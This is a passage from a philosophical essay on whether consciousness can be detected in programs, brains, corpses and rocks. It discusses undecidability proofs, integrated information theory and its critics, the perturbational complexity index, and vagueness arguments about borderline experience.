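But some traits that depend on a program's inner workings are undecidable too. For example, no algorithm can decide whether any given program ever reaches a particular line of its text, because *t* reaches its second step only if *a* stops. Fox also proves that a finite number of exceptions makes no difference. If experience depended on behaviour alone, except that a thousand further programs also had it, a detector could store those programs in a list. It would still have to solve the problem that Rice proved unsolvable.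 LaForge's second claim could therefore be true, but it needs a different proof.

### Hertel's proof

In the unpublished manuscript *On The Computability of Detecting Machine Consciousness*, Hertel (2025) tries to provide one. Hertel assumes a form of computational functionalism in which some programs have experience, ordinary software such as a spreadsheet has none, and any program that simulates a conscious program is also conscious.

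Hertel first argues that Rice's theorem doesn't settle the question. If his assumptions are true, there is a program *X* that ignores its input, has a brief experience and then answers yes. Another program answers yes at once and has no experience. The two programs compute the same function, so the function a program computes doesn't determine whether it has an experience. A programmer could also add *X* to the beginning of a spreadsheet program and give it an experience without changing any of its results. Hertel leaves open whether every conscious program has an unconscious equivalent.

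We also can't adapt the proof of Rice's theorem by making *X* the second step of *t*. If *a* stops, *t* will have an experience. But *a* might be conscious and never stop, in which case the detector would still correctly output yes for *t*.

Hertel instead adapts Turing's proof about halting. Suppose that *C* is a perfect detector, which takes a program and an input and determines whether the program would have any experience while running on that input. Suppose also that *C* never has any experience itself. We can then build a program *D* that takes the text of any program and uses *C* to determine whether that program would have any experience while running on its own text. *D* stops if *C* outputs yes, and runs *X* if *C* outputs no.

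Now we run *D* on its own text. If *C* outputs that *D* will have experience, *D* stops without having any. If *C* outputs that it won't, *D* runs *X* and has experience. *C* is wrong either way, so no detector without experience can be right about every program. *Life, The Mind, and Everything* (Prok, 2016) had already used nearly the same construction.

Hertel's suggestion that it "takes one to know one" when recognising consciousness makes the result sound more interesting than it is. If *C* has an experience while examining *D*, then *D* has one too, because *D* runs *C* as one of its parts. "Yes" is then the right answer, and *D* can't make it false. Any experience at all lets *C* escape this particular trap, but that is no reason to think its experience would help it judge other programs.

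The proof also assumes very little about experience. Hertel points out that it would work as well if certain computations made Napoleon's ghost appear, provided that ordinary software didn't make it appear and that simulating a program that did would also make it appear.

He conjectures that conscious detectors are impossible as well but doesn't prove it. His assumptions seem almost enough to prove it. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a whole-number solution. A program could try one set of whole numbers after another in such an equation and run *X* if it finds a solution. The only further assumption needed is that trying the numbers, like a spreadsheet's arithmetic, involves no experience. The program then has an experience exactly when the equation has a solution, so a perfect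 detector, conscious or not, would let us decide for every such equation whether it has a solution, which is impossible.

Hertel also considers an easier problem, whether a program has any experience within its first *n* steps. He argues that an algorithm could solve it if experience follows laws of physics, and if a computer could simulate those laws and report when the ones governing experience took effect. This assumes most of what a theory of consciousness would have to establish. On his assumption about simulation, the detector would also have the experiences it detected.

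He then proves that a detector without experience can't always answer this question correctly in slightly fewer than *n* steps. He takes the two results to suggest that a small cut in the time allowed could make detection impossible. But the detector in the positive result had no time limit and could have experiences, so the comparison doesn't show that a small cut would matter.

### What undecidability leaves possible

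These proofs rule out only an algorithm that is right about every program. Fox stresses that Rice's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from finding out whether a particular program has a property. For example, we know that a program whose only instruction is to output 0 will stop. A test for halting can answer "stops", "runs forever" or "unknown" and never make a mistake, as long as it answers "unknown" often enough.

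Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, proposed a one-sided test of this kind for personhood, which he called a nonperson predicate. It returns either "not a person" or "unknown". It must never return "not a person" for a program that is a person, but it may return "unknown" for many programs that aren't. Someone who wanted to simulate human behaviour without creating a person could run only programs for which it returned "not a person".

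A test that clears only programs that stop within a hundred steps would almost certainly be safe but nearly useless. To clear more complicated programs, its designer would need good reasons to think they weren't persons. The designer of a one-sided test for experience would face the same difficulty and would have to be more cautious, since an animal might feel pain without being a person. Designers can build such tests despite undecidability, but without an accepted criterion of experience, it is hard to justify clearing any but the simplest programs.

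These results are also limited because physical computers have finite memory, while Turing's proof concerns programs that may use as much memory as they need. A computer with *b* bits of memory, counting the settings of its processor, has at most 2^*b* states. If it receives no new input and hasn't stopped after 2^*b* steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. We could therefore decide whether it stops by watching it for that many steps. But with only 1,000 bits, this could take about 10³⁰¹ steps, so the method is useless in practice.

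For any finite collection of programs, some algorithm classifies all of them correctly, because it can look up each answer in a list. For a single program, either a detector that always outputs yes or one that always outputs no is correct. We don't know which because we have no agreed criterion for subjective experience, not because of Rice's theorem.

An undecidable property can also be real. Every program either stops on a given input or doesn't, whether or not anyone can find out. So if no algorithm could identify all the programs with experience, that wouldn't mean we had to decide by convention which ones had it. Nor would it mean that experience was a substantive property. The property of computing either *n* + 1 or *n*² is also undecidable, by Rice's theorem, but it is an arbitrary combination, like being either a living human or a teaspoon.

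### Assigning a program to a rock

A detector of the kind these proofs consider takes the text of a program as input, so someone has to decide which program, if any, a rock is running before using the detector on it. Under Putnam's mappings, the rock runs so many automata that the detector might find the property in some of them but not in others. Similarly, the detector might find the property in the program the woman's brain ran when she was awake, but it can't determine whether her dead brain still runs that program.

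Rice's theorem applies only to nontrivial properties, which some programs have and others lack. The common belief that rocks and corpses feel nothing also doesn't establish that experience is such a property. One could hold that they feel nothing because they run no programs, while everything that runs a program has some experience. Experience would then be a nontrivial property of objects but a trivial property of programs. A detector could output "yes" for every program, and the difficult question would be which objects run programs.

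## Scoring systems by integrated information or brain complexity

Supporters of integrated information theory calculate whether an object has experience, and how much, from its physical parts and how those parts affect one another. Unlike functionalists, they don't first have to settle which programs the object runs. Neuroscientists also use a more modest score, the perturbational complexity index, which measures how a brain responds to a magnetic pulse. They developed it for people, many of whom can't speak, rather than for objects like rocks.

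### From features of experience to a number

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, set out the current version of the theory. They begin with the existence of experience and with five features that they think every conceivable experience has. An experience exists for its subject, is specific, forms a single whole, has definite limits and has structure. They turn each of these into a postulate, a requirement on any physical system that has experience:

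- **Existence.** Its parts must be able to affect things and be open to effects.
- **Intrinsicality.** It must have effects on itself, not only on its surroundings.
- **Information.** Its present state must pick out a particular past state and a particular next state.
- **Integration.** It must do this as a whole, so that cutting it into separate parts would lose something.
- **Exclusion.** It must consist of a definite set of parts at a definite level of detail.
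- **Composition.** Its parts, singly and in groups, must have their own causes and effects within it.

Albantakis and colleagues describe the step from the five features of experience to the postulates as an inference to a good explanation, so someone could accept the features and still doubt the postulates.

The calculation starts from a table that gives, for every state of the system, the probability of each possible next state. An experimenter could in principle fill it in by putting the system into each state and recording what follows. The table therefore covers states the system never reaches on its own, as Chalmers's definition of implementation does.

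Two numbers come out of the table. The first, φₛ, determines whether a set of parts has experience at all. To find it, we imagine cutting some of the connections between the parts and replacing the signals they carried with random noise. For a given cut, the loss is

*p* × log₂(*p*/*q*),

where *p* is the probability that the present state leads to the next state it picks out, and *q* is the same probability after the cut. A similar calculation covers the past state, and the smaller of the two results counts. We repeat this for every possible cut and use the weakest one, where the loss is smallest for the number of connections affected. If any cut makes no difference, φₛ is 0.

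The second number, Φ, measures how much experience the system has. It adds up the contributions of every group of parts that has irreducible causes and effects within the system, and of the ways these causes and effects overlap.

### Two pairs of switches

Suppose two switches, A and B, each copy the other's present state at every step. If A is on and B is off, then A will be off and B on at the next step. The present state guarantees the next one, so *p* = 1. If we cut both connections, each switch follows a random signal and ends up in the right state half the time, so both are right a quarter of the time and *q* = ¼. The loss is 1 × log₂ 4 = 2. The present state determines the past state with the same certainty, so the loss for the past is also 2.

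We could also cut only the connection from A to B. Then *q* = ½ and the loss is 1. The loss per connection cut is the same in both cases, since 2/2 = 1/1. Albantakis and colleagues break such ties by taking the larger loss, so φₛ = 2 for the pair. Each switch alone scores zero, because its own state has no effect on what it does next.

Now suppose the switches are unconnected and each keeps its state. This pair is just as predictable, so *p* is again 1. Cutting the pair in two changes nothing, so *q* is also 1, and since log₂ 1 = 0, φₛ = 0. According to the theory, the pair has no experience, but each switch might have a trace of it, because its present state fixes its next one and the theory allows single units to qualify.

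The copying pair has Φ = 4. If A is on, B must have been on one step earlier and will be on one step later. This link between a cause and an effect has a value of 1 in the theory. The cause and effect also overlap, since both concern the same switch in the same state, and this adds another 1. B contributes 2 in the same way, and the two switches taken together add nothing further.

Larger systems can score far higher, depending on their wiring. Albantakis and colleagues compare networks of six units. In a ring where each unit copies the one before it, with a little noise, Φ is 7.65. In a lattice with more varied connections, 24 groups of units have irreducible causes and effects, which overlap in over 600,000 ways, and Φ is 6,747.

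### One boundary and one grain

A brain contains countless overlapping sets of parts that are candidates for experience. Under the exclusion postulate, only the set with the highest φₛ among those that overlap has experience. In one of the small networks that Albantakis and colleagues analyse, a unit scores 0.06 alone, 0.17 with a second unit, and 0.13 with a third added. Under this rule, only the pair of these three has experience, although the single unit and the trio also score above zero.

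The same rule selects the grain by picking the combination of units, time steps and states that gives the highest φₛ. The units might be atoms, neurons or brain regions, the steps might last microseconds or minutes, and a neuron might have two states or 256. The theory thus offers an answer to all three kinds of arbitrariness. It needs no mapping to an abstract program, it selects the boundary and the grain by maximizing φₛ, and it attributes some experience to any selected set of parts with a score above zero.

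A drawback is that experience can depend on what happens outside a system. Scientific American's *Can Integrated Information Theory Explain Consciousness?* describes a hypothetical workshop whose members communicate so intensely that the group scores higher than any of them. The group would then become conscious and its members would become unconscious "zombies". The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch has argued that this conflicts with intrinsicality, the requirement that experience exist for the system itself. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, reply that intrinsic experience must be independent of any observer's viewpoint, but that outside matter may still affect it. Their reply removes the contradiction, but it also abandons the idea, used in step 4 of the argument from rocks and corpses, that physical facts about the woman herself fix whether she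 has experience.

### The rock, the corpse and the silent cortex

Tononi and Koch deny experience to aggregates such as heaps of sand, but allow that some very simple systems may have a little. A rock seems to be an aggregate. Its grains affect their neighbours, but they don't appear to form a whole whose present state constrains its past and future much more than the states of its parts do. If so, small pieces of the rock have more integrated information than the whole rock, and under the exclusion postulate the rock itself has no experience. *How to be an integrated information theorist without losing your body* adds that, according to the theory, a system without a maximum of φₛ exists, at best, from the perspective of some other conscious being.

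It is less clear what experience, if any, the small pieces have. Barrett and colleagues read the theory as dividing all of space among conscious patches, with no gaps, although most patches have almost no content. The theory's supporters call these nearly empty patches "ontological dust". For readers who dislike this result, Barrett and colleagues suggest calling the dust "proto-consciousness" and reserving "consciousness" for causal structures above a certain level of complexity. But someone would then have to choose that level, and the theory would lose its advantage over criteria that use a threshold.

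The verdict on the corpse depends on the distinction between inactive and *inactivated* units. An inactive neuron is silent but would fire if it received the right signals, while an inactivated one can't fire whatever signals it receives. Albantakis and colleagues show the difference in a five-unit network, where Φ is 10.79 when one particular unit is on. When that unit is off but still working, Φ is slightly higher, because the unit's silence also carries information about the system's past and future. When they fix the unit permanently off, it drops out of the system and Φ falls to 3.31.

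An hour after the woman's death, all her neurons are inactivated (unable to fire), so the large causal structure they supported is gone. Cells that are still alive might form tiny conscious patches, as the pieces of the rock might.

Albantakis and colleagues accept that a cortex that is silent but in working order could have experience, perhaps of empty space or of what some meditators call "pure presence". This seems to conflict with the case of the cooled patients, who remembered nothing from when their EEG was flat. A defender can reply that deep cold stops neurons from responding at all, which would make them inactivated rather than just silent.

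A brain silenced by a barbiturate might be a better test, since neurons in rats given a large dose were still able to fire. But a person in that state couldn't report anything at the time, and if she remembered nothing afterwards, a defender of the claim could say that her silent cortex had stored no memory. This makes the claim very hard to check, although it is coherent.

### Three machines that run the same automaton

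Integrated information theory ties experience to physical causes and effects, so it allows two systems that carry out the same computation to differ in experience. Albantakis and colleagues illustrate this with three simple devices, each with three parts that can be on or off. Each device opens a tollgate after counting eight coins. All three respond identically to every series of coins, and each device as a whole cycles through eight states. In the terms used for the rock, all three implement the same finite-state automaton.

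The devices differ, however, in how their parts affect one another, and so do their scores. The first device has a Φ of 21.01 and the second has 3.64. In the third, the first part affects the other two but nothing affects it in return, so φₛ is 0 and the device splits into two smaller systems. If the theory is right, implementing the automaton can't be enough for experience.

A functionalist could answer that an automaton with only eight undivided states leaves out too much detail. Chalmers's combinatorial-state automata give each part its own rules, and at that level of detail the three devices no longer perform the same computation. The two views then agree about many systems but still disagree about an ordinary computer simulating a brain.

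### Why a grid of logic gates scores so high

Aaronson objects that, under the theory, some very simple circuits score higher than any brain. He used an earlier version of Φ. To calculate it, we divide a system into two groups of parts, A and B, give A random inputs while keeping B's inputs fixed, and measure how much B's outputs vary. Then we do the reverse and add the two results. Φ is the sum for the division where that sum is smallest relative to the size of the smaller group.

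Aaronson first considered a circuit that multiplies a list of *n* numbers, each between 0 and *p* − 1, by a fixed table called a Vandermonde matrix. Engineers use the same mathematics in the error-correcting codes that let a DVD player read a scratched disc. The operation mixes the numbers so thoroughly that every group of outputs depends as much as it can on every group of inputs. For a slightly altered version of the circuit,

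Φ = (*n*/2) log₂ *p*,

which is half of all the information the circuit holds. Doubling the length of the list doubles Φ, and there is no limit. Aaronson estimated that with about 10¹⁴ numbers, which existing computers could handle, Φ would exceed any plausible upper bound for the human brain.

A type of network called an expander gets nearly the same result even though each gate connects directly to only a few others, perhaps three, as in a real circuit. Any group of its gates, up to a certain size, connects to a larger group on the other side. So however we divide an expander, the number of connections we cut grows in proportion to the size of the smaller part, and for a roughly equal division Φ grows in proportion to *n*.

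For a square grid of *n* gates, each connected only to its neighbours, Φ grows as √*n*. Dividing a grid of a million gates down the middle cuts about 1,000 connections, and dividing one of 100 million cuts about 10,000. This growth is slower but still has no limit. Dividing a row of gates cuts only one connection, however long the row is, so its Φ stays small.

In his reply to Aaronson, Tononi agreed that a large expander made of XOR gates (which output 1 when exactly one of their two inputs is 1) would be conscious, and added that a plain square grid would be too. To make this seem less strange, he noted that even our experience of a blank wall contains a great deal of structure, since we are aware of many places, some above or to the left of others, some near and some far. He argued that a physical system has to produce all these relations, and that the causal relations in a grid have the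 right form whether its gates are on or off.

Aaronson answered that seeing a wall feels like something, but this doesn't suggest that being a wall does. He also pointed out that our experience of looking at a rope has a rich order from one end to the other, yet a row of logic gates scores very low. Tononi's argument might explain what a grid would experience if it were conscious, but it gives no independent reason to believe that it is.

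Barrett and colleagues offer a different defence. They accept that Φ has no upper limit even for a grid of inactive gates, but deny that a high Φ means a lot of consciousness. The grid's state never changes, so its experience never changes. They suggest it would have a single experience when it was assembled and no more while it stayed inactive. That experience would be of an empty space, without objects or a sense of time. If we also count variety over time and complexity of content, the grid has only minimal consciousness.

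This defence makes the grid less of a problem for the theory, but it also weakens the theory, because Albantakis and colleagues identify Φ with the quantity of consciousness. The defence also works best for an inactive grid. Aaronson had proposed repeatedly feeding his circuit's output back in as its next input, so that its state keeps changing. Such a circuit also needn't have the simple layout of a grid, so neither part of the defence clearly applies to it.

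Accepting that the grid is conscious also makes it less certain that a rock is not. Many rocks consist of crystals, whose atoms form a regular lattice and exert forces on their neighbours. If a lattice of gates is conscious because every division cuts many two-way connections, a lattice of atoms might be too. A defender could reply that heat makes the atoms' movements too random, since noise lowers φₛ. That may be true, but nobody has shown it by calculation.

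### Whether there is a single correct Φ

Nobody could do that calculation with the present theory. Barrett and colleagues explain that φₛ and Φ have no defined value for real physical systems, including brains. The formulas require the probability of the next state given only the present one, but at many levels of description, or grains, the next state also depends on the past. For example, describing a neuron only as firing or silent leaves out how long it has been recovering since it last fired, which affects when it can fire again. Since the theory has to compare every possible grain, a single grain with this kind of dependence on the past leaves the maximum undefined.

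Continuous quantities cause a second problem. The formulas treat all possible states as equally likely, which is impossible for a voltage with no definite upper or lower limit. So far, people have calculated φₛ and Φ only for small imaginary networks like the pairs of switches. The verdicts on the woman, her corpse and the rock are informal estimates of what a finished theory would imply.

In 2014, Aaronson found at least three versions of Φ in use, along with a newer one that Tononi faulted him for not using. He could see no derivation of any of them from the postulates, and asked why the formula kept changing if the postulates fixed it. He was also much less sure of those postulates than of his own, that he is conscious and his toaster isn't.

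The definition he used did not always determine a single value of Φ. In the original Vandermonde circuit, every way of dividing the circuit tied for the smallest relative result, but the corresponding values of Φ ranged from 2 log₂ *p* to *n* log₂ *p*. He broke the tie by making half the outputs copies of the others, which made the circuit less integrated in any ordinary sense but gave it a definite and very large Φ.

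Albantakis and colleagues have partly answered these complaints. They argue that their measure of information is the only one with three properties that the postulates require, and they have a rule for ties. But the rule affects the score even for a system as simple as the two copying switches. The switches have a φₛ of 2 because the rule picks the larger loss when two cuts tie. If it picked the smaller, φₛ would be 1. Albantakis and colleagues justify this choice by the principle that what exists is whatever exists the most. They add this principle to the five features of experience, and it is much less obvious than those features. Barrett and colleagues think that even if someone repairs the mathematics, supporters will still have to prove that no other formula fits the postulates.

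### The unfolding argument

In a feed-forward network, signals travel in only one direction, so no part affects anything that affects it. Its φₛ is always 0, because there are no connections from later parts to earlier ones to cut. But we can turn any network with loops into a feed-forward network that behaves the same way for as long as we like, by making a copy of the network for every time step and sending the signals from each copy to the next. If we simulated a brain in steps of a millisecond, we would need a thousand copies for each second of behaviour.

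In *The unfolding argument*, Adrien Doerig, Aaron Schurger and colleagues (2019) use this fact against integrated information theory and any other theory that makes experience depend on causal structure. Suppose someone unfolds the woman's brain. The original and the unfolded network respond identically in every experiment, and both report a headache. Integrated information theory implies that only the original has one. Our evidence about experience comes from reports and other behaviour, which are the same in both cases. If we trust the unfolded network's report, the theory is false. If we don't, Doerig and colleagues argue, no experiment could support the theory's claim that the unfolded network has no headache.

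Albantakis and colleagues accept that a system with no experience could perform any behaviour that a conscious one can, and they conclude that behaviour is a poor guide to experience in systems built differently from us. They develop the theory on human brains, where nearly everyone trusts reports, and then extend it to other systems on the grounds that it best explains what we find in ourselves. Scientists often reason this way about things they can't observe directly, such as the centre of the Sun.

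This reply is reasonable, since a theory can be testable even if some of its consequences aren't. But extending the theory beyond people requires evidence that separates causal structure from everything that accompanies it in people. Every human brain has loops, so we can't compare people who have them with people who don't, and a functionalist can explain the same reports by what the brain computes. Functionalists face a similar problem if they deny experience to Block's giant lookup table, because they too are then claiming that two systems with identical reports differ in experience.

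### The 2025 test against global workspace theory

Neuroscientists can test what rival theories predict about human brains. Global neuronal workspace theory, advocated by the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, holds that we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it across widely separated regions, and that the front of the brain plays an important part in this. Supporters of integrated information theory instead expect consciousness to be located mainly towards the back of the cortex, where the wiring resembles the lattices that score highly under their theory.

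*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, a 2025 paper by Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, directly compared the two theories. Supporters of both, including Tononi, Koch and Dehaene, agreed on the experiments and predictions with neutral researchers before anyone collected the data. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols, each clearly visible for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging, with sensors that detect the brain's magnetic fields, and with electrodes already implanted inside the skulls of some patients with epilepsy.

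Integrated information theorists had predicted that activity at the back of the cortex would last as long as the picture was shown, and that regions there would stay synchronised with one another. Workspace theorists had predicted that the front of the brain would carry information about what the person was aware of, with a burst of activity when the picture appeared and another when it disappeared.

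Activity in some areas at the back of the brain lasted as long as the picture, as integrated information theorists had predicted, but the researchers didn't find the lasting synchronisation they had also predicted between regions there. Ferrante and colleagues regard the missing synchronisation as a challenge to the claim that connections within the network specify consciousness. The researchers also found information about the pictures in part of the frontal cortex, and brief synchronisation between frontal and visual areas, as workspace theorists had predicted. But the frontal cortex carried little information about some features of what people saw, and the second burst that workspace theorists had predicted was mostly missing.

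These results count more against particular claims about the human brain than against the mathematics. Nobody measured φₛ or Φ, and a supporter could keep the postulates and revise the claims about anatomy. The participants were also awake throughout and consciously saw every picture. The experiment compared different contents of experience, so it has little bearing on whether a corpse or a rock has any experience.

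### The perturbational complexity index

Research inspired by the theory has been more successful at telling conscious people from unconscious ones. A researcher holds a magnetic coil against a person's head and delivers a brief pulse that produces a current in a small area of cortex. An EEG records how the rest of the brain responds over the next fraction of a second. After averaging many pulses, a computer marks which areas responded at each moment, giving a grid of ones and zeros, and then compresses the grid like a file. Adenauer Casali and colleagues introduced the perturbational complexity index in 2013. It is the length of the compressed grid, scaled to between 0 and 1.

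In deep sleep and under many anaesthetics, the response stays near the coil or looks much the same at every electrode, so the grid compresses well and the index is low. In awake people, the response spreads across the cortex and differs between regions, so the index is higher.

Silvia Casarotto and colleagues tested the index in 2016 on 150 people, some healthy and some with brain injuries, who could say whether they had been conscious. Some were awake, and others were asleep or under anaesthesia and described after waking what they had experienced, if anything. A threshold of 0.31 separated the conscious conditions from the unconscious ones without error. The researchers had chosen the threshold to fit these data, so some of that accuracy was to be expected.

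They then applied the same threshold to 81 patients who couldn't communicate. Thirty-eight were in a minimally conscious state, meaning they showed small but definite signs of awareness. The index put 36 of them above the threshold and missed two, an error rate of about 5%. The other 43 were in a vegetative state and showed no such signs, but nine of them also scored above the threshold. Those nine might have been conscious without being able to show it, or the index might have been wrong about them. Nobody knows which patients in this group were conscious, so its error rate can't be calculated.

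The index does not measure Φ, even roughly. Barrett and colleagues compare it to using gross domestic product as a sign of a country's standard of living. The two often go together, but no formula connects them, so we can't put a limit on the error. An approximation also needs a defined quantity to approximate, and Φ has no defined value for a brain. Barrett and colleagues also note that the results fit weaker versions of integrated information theory and arguably other theories, including global workspace theory. A doctor can therefore use the index without accepting what integrated information theory implies about logic gates.

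The corpse and the rock would both score 0, since neither would produce the kind of response that the EEG measures. That agrees with the common view but adds almost nothing to it, because a method that detects responses in living cortex can't register experience in something without living cortex, even if it is there. We could adapt the test to other objects by striking each one and measuring how complicated its vibrations were. Some lifeless objects would probably score high, and we would have no reason to apply the figure of 0.31 to them.

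The threshold works for people because Casarotto and colleagues could compare the index with what people said, and because human brains are similar enough that one person's result is evidence about another's. Even in people, the comparison assumes that those who report nothing on waking felt nothing. A lower score for a bee might reflect less experience, a smaller brain or a poorer fit between the brain and the electrodes, and we can't tell which because bees can't report what they experience. Calibrating the index requires reports, which we can get only from beings we already believe are conscious.

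## Whether there can be a sharp line between having experience and lacking it

Casarotto's threshold of 0.31 separates conscious people from unconscious ones, but nobody thinks experience itself begins at exactly 0.31. Most things experience might depend on come in degrees, so it is hard to see how it could begin or end at an exact point. We can examine this by connecting the awake woman to the corpse, and then to the rock, by steps so small that no single step seems to matter.

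### Two gradual series

The first series is the woman's death, from when she is awake until an hour after her heart stops. One-second steps are too coarse, because people can lose consciousness within seconds when blood stops reaching the brain. Dividing the hour into millionths of a second gives 3.6 billion steps, and her brain hardly changes from one to the next. Her experience might stop and restart along the way, for example if the surge of activity in some dying brains involves experience. The puzzle requires only that she has experience at the beginning and her body has none at the end.

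The second series runs from the woman to the rock through ever simpler systems. Some of these could be real animals, such as chimpanzees, lizards, snails and jellyfish, but the gaps between them are large. We have to imagine the rest, each differing from the last by a single cell or molecule. Near the end is a thermostat, in which a strip of two metals bends as the room cools and closes a switch that turns on the heating. If we stiffen the strip in many small steps, it bends less and less until it never closes the switch. We can then turn the strip into a rock by replacing its atoms one at a time.

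Both series lead to the same puzzle, because these four claims can't all be true:

1. The first member of the series has experience and the last has none.
2. Each member differs only very slightly, in physical terms, from the next.
3. No difference that slight can separate something that has experience from something that lacks it.
4. Every member either has experience or lacks it.

At the first moment the woman has experience. By claims 2 and 3, she can't lack it at the second moment, so by claim 4 she still has it. The same reasoning applies to every later moment, and after 3.6 billion steps it implies that her dead body has experience, which contradicts claim 1. Philosophers call this kind of puzzle a sorites, from the Greek word for heap, because removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap.

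We built the series to make claim 2 true, so we have to reject one of the others. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, divides the possibilities into four: there is a sharp line (claim 3 is false), some cases are borderline (claim 4 is false), everything has experience, or nothing does. The last two both make claim 1 false.

The question of a sharp line arises even for those who, like Frankish, deny that anything has experience. Schwitzgebel points out that people who reject phenomenal consciousness as philosophers usually conceive it will still want a word for what awake people have and stones lack. They can then ask whether that property has a sharp boundary.

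### A line that looks arbitrary

Some properties have exact boundaries. A number either equals 4 or doesn't, and 3.999 doesn't. Baldness depends on how many hairs a man has and how thick they are, and no particular hair marks the boundary. Schwitzgebel argues that on most scientific theories experience is more like baldness. If information becomes conscious when enough of the brain can use it, we can ask how much of the brain is enough, which processes must be able to use the information and for how long. If experience requires flexible learning, we can ask how flexible the learning must be.

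Computation also has trouble providing the exact boundary that biology lacks. A finite-state automaton has a definite table of rules, but physical objects follow such rules only more or less reliably. As the woman's neurons run out of energy, they become less and less likely to respond to a signal as they once did. A functionalist would have to say how reliable they must be to still implement the automaton, and any exact figure would look as arbitrary as an exact number of hairs for baldness.

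Defenders of a sharp line can point to sudden changes elsewhere in nature. Water cools steadily and then freezes, and a wooden beam bends under a growing load and then snaps. Schwitzgebel replies that freezing and snapping aren't perfectly sharp, because seen closely enough they pass through intermediate stages. He adds that they change many things at once. For example, a block of ice can support a coin or bruise a toe, which liquid water can't.

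We don't always find such a cluster of changes where experience seems to begin or end. Waking up comes close, but it doesn't always mark the start of experience, because dreams are experiences too. Under anaesthesia, different brain networks can change at different times. Biologists also haven't found a moment in fetal development, or a gap between species, where everything changes together. If experience appeared suddenly while memory, attention and planning hardly changed, as a defender of a sharp line could claim, then gaining or losing it would make almost no difference to what anyone does, and we couldn't detect the change with the evidence we normally use.

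The dying woman is a better case for a sudden change because so much of her brain fails so quickly. But even a rapid failure has stages. And if her experience did end abruptly, that wouldn't show that other series, such as the one from the woman to the rock, have equally abrupt boundaries.

Another defence of a sharp line supposes that the first experience is very small. Schwitzgebel compares this to owning a single penny, which is hardly more than owning nothing but still definitely different from it. We can imagine a person's visual field shrinking to a grey dot, which then disappears. A change this small needn't come with large changes in behaviour or brain activity.

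It is hard to find an animal whose experience could be that small. Lizards have complex vision, so if a lizard sees anything consciously, it presumably sees more than a dot. The same is true of ants and snails, which also detect far more than the minimum. Anything that could have only a speck of experience is much further down the series, and a view that attributes experience to things that simple is close to panpsychism.

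People who think every vague term has a hidden sharp boundary can reject claim 3, which solves the puzzle without any special assumption about experience. But whether the dying woman is still in pain seems to matter far more than exactly where baldness begins.

### Borderline cases

Schwitzgebel rejects claim 4. He thinks some systems neither definitely have experience nor definitely lack it, just as some men are neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald. He argues for this mainly by elimination, rejecting sharp lines and setting aside the views that everything has experience or that nothing does. He assumes that experience depends on the kinds of natural process that scientists study, so his argument is not aimed at people who reject this.

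A borderline case in this sense is one where it would be neither quite right to say that someone is having an experience, even a confused one, nor quite right to say that she isn't. A dim or confused experience is still definitely an experience. Someone who has just woken up may not know where she is, but she is definitely having an experience of being confused. Someone who pictures a speckled hen may not picture any particular number of speckles, but she is definitely picturing something.

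Schwitzgebel suggests several possible borderline cases of experience, though he doesn't claim that any of them is certain. They include snails, fetuses at some stage of development, and people passing between dreamless sleep and dreaming. Another involves a picture that researchers show briefly and then mask. Most people consciously see it if it appears for 200 milliseconds, but ordinarily they don't if it appears for only 30. At some duration in between, it might be indeterminate whether they consciously see it.

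The usual objection to borderline cases of experience is that nobody can imagine one. If we try to imagine what it is like to be a borderline snail, we imagine either some faint experience or none at all. Schwitzgebel once had the same difficulty. He wrote in *One reason I'm worried about my concept* (2009) that he could imagine it being vague whether a bottle was in a backpack, perhaps because it was hanging half out, but couldn't imagine it being vague whether something had experience.

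He now thinks the objection requires something impossible, because if we could imagine what a state was definitely like, it would be a definite experience, not a borderline one. He likens this to unreasonably refusing to believe in borderline shades of green until someone produces one that matches a sample of definite green. He also compares borderline experience to imaginary numbers. Mathematicians can use a number whose square is −1 without contradiction, even though a pupil can't picture 3*i* sheep.

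Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of Michael Tye's *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* offers a further explanation. Nagel thought that we can imagine an experience from the inside by putting ourselves into a state that resembles it. But a state that resembled a borderline experience would presumably be borderline too, so even if we succeeded in imagining one, we wouldn't have a clear picture of it.

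These replies show that our failure to imagine borderline cases is weak evidence against them. But the replies don't make it much easier to understand how there could be no definite answer to whether a dying woman is in pain. Schwitzgebel accepts that we will remain somewhat dissatisfied until there is a better theory of consciousness.

It is also unclear where the borderline cases begin. If there is a last moment at which the woman definitely has experience, that moment marks another sharp line. But the same problem arises for "bald" and "heap", and philosophers disagree about how to solve it. Because the problem applies to vagueness in general, it gives us no special reason to deny that experience is vague.

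David Papineau thinks "conscious" is indeterminate in a different way. He compares it to a traditional Inuit word for whale oil. When traders introduced a petroleum product that looked and worked the same, there may have been no answer to whether the word applied to it, because nothing had settled whether the word referred to the substance or to its use. "Conscious" might similarly refer either to a biological state or to the function that state performs in people. If so, it could be indeterminate whether a silicon copy of a person has experience, even if the copy isn't a borderline case. Schwitzgebel is less sure about this kind of indeterminacy, because he thinks the word refers to one obvious property that our experiences share.

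### The case against vagueness

In *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (2008), Michael Antony sets out conditions we must meet to conceive of a borderline case of anything. According to Schwitzgebel, one is that we can picture a series in which some feature changes gradually from clear cases to clear non-cases. For baldness, that feature is the amount of hair. Antony argues that experience has no such feature.

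Antony argues that the ordinary concept of experience is sharp. Having a point of view can't be what makes it vague, because anything with a point of view already has experience. The number of active neurons can't be either, because dualists and materialists share the concept, so it can't include the assumption that experience depends on neurons.

*Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* (Antony, 2006) argues that if the concept of experience is sharp and correct, experience can't be a complex physical or functional property. Common forms of functionalism would then be false, and so would forms of dualism in which such properties give rise to experience. This would undermine the final step of the argument from rocks and corpses, that experience is a property of computations, at least if the computations are as complex as a brain's.

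Simon (2016), in *Vagueness and Zombies*, agrees that experience has no borderline cases but finds serious problems in Antony's argument. For example, someone might think that the concept of a conscious being includes having a certain functional complexity. Complexity could then play the same role for experience that the amount of hair plays for baldness.

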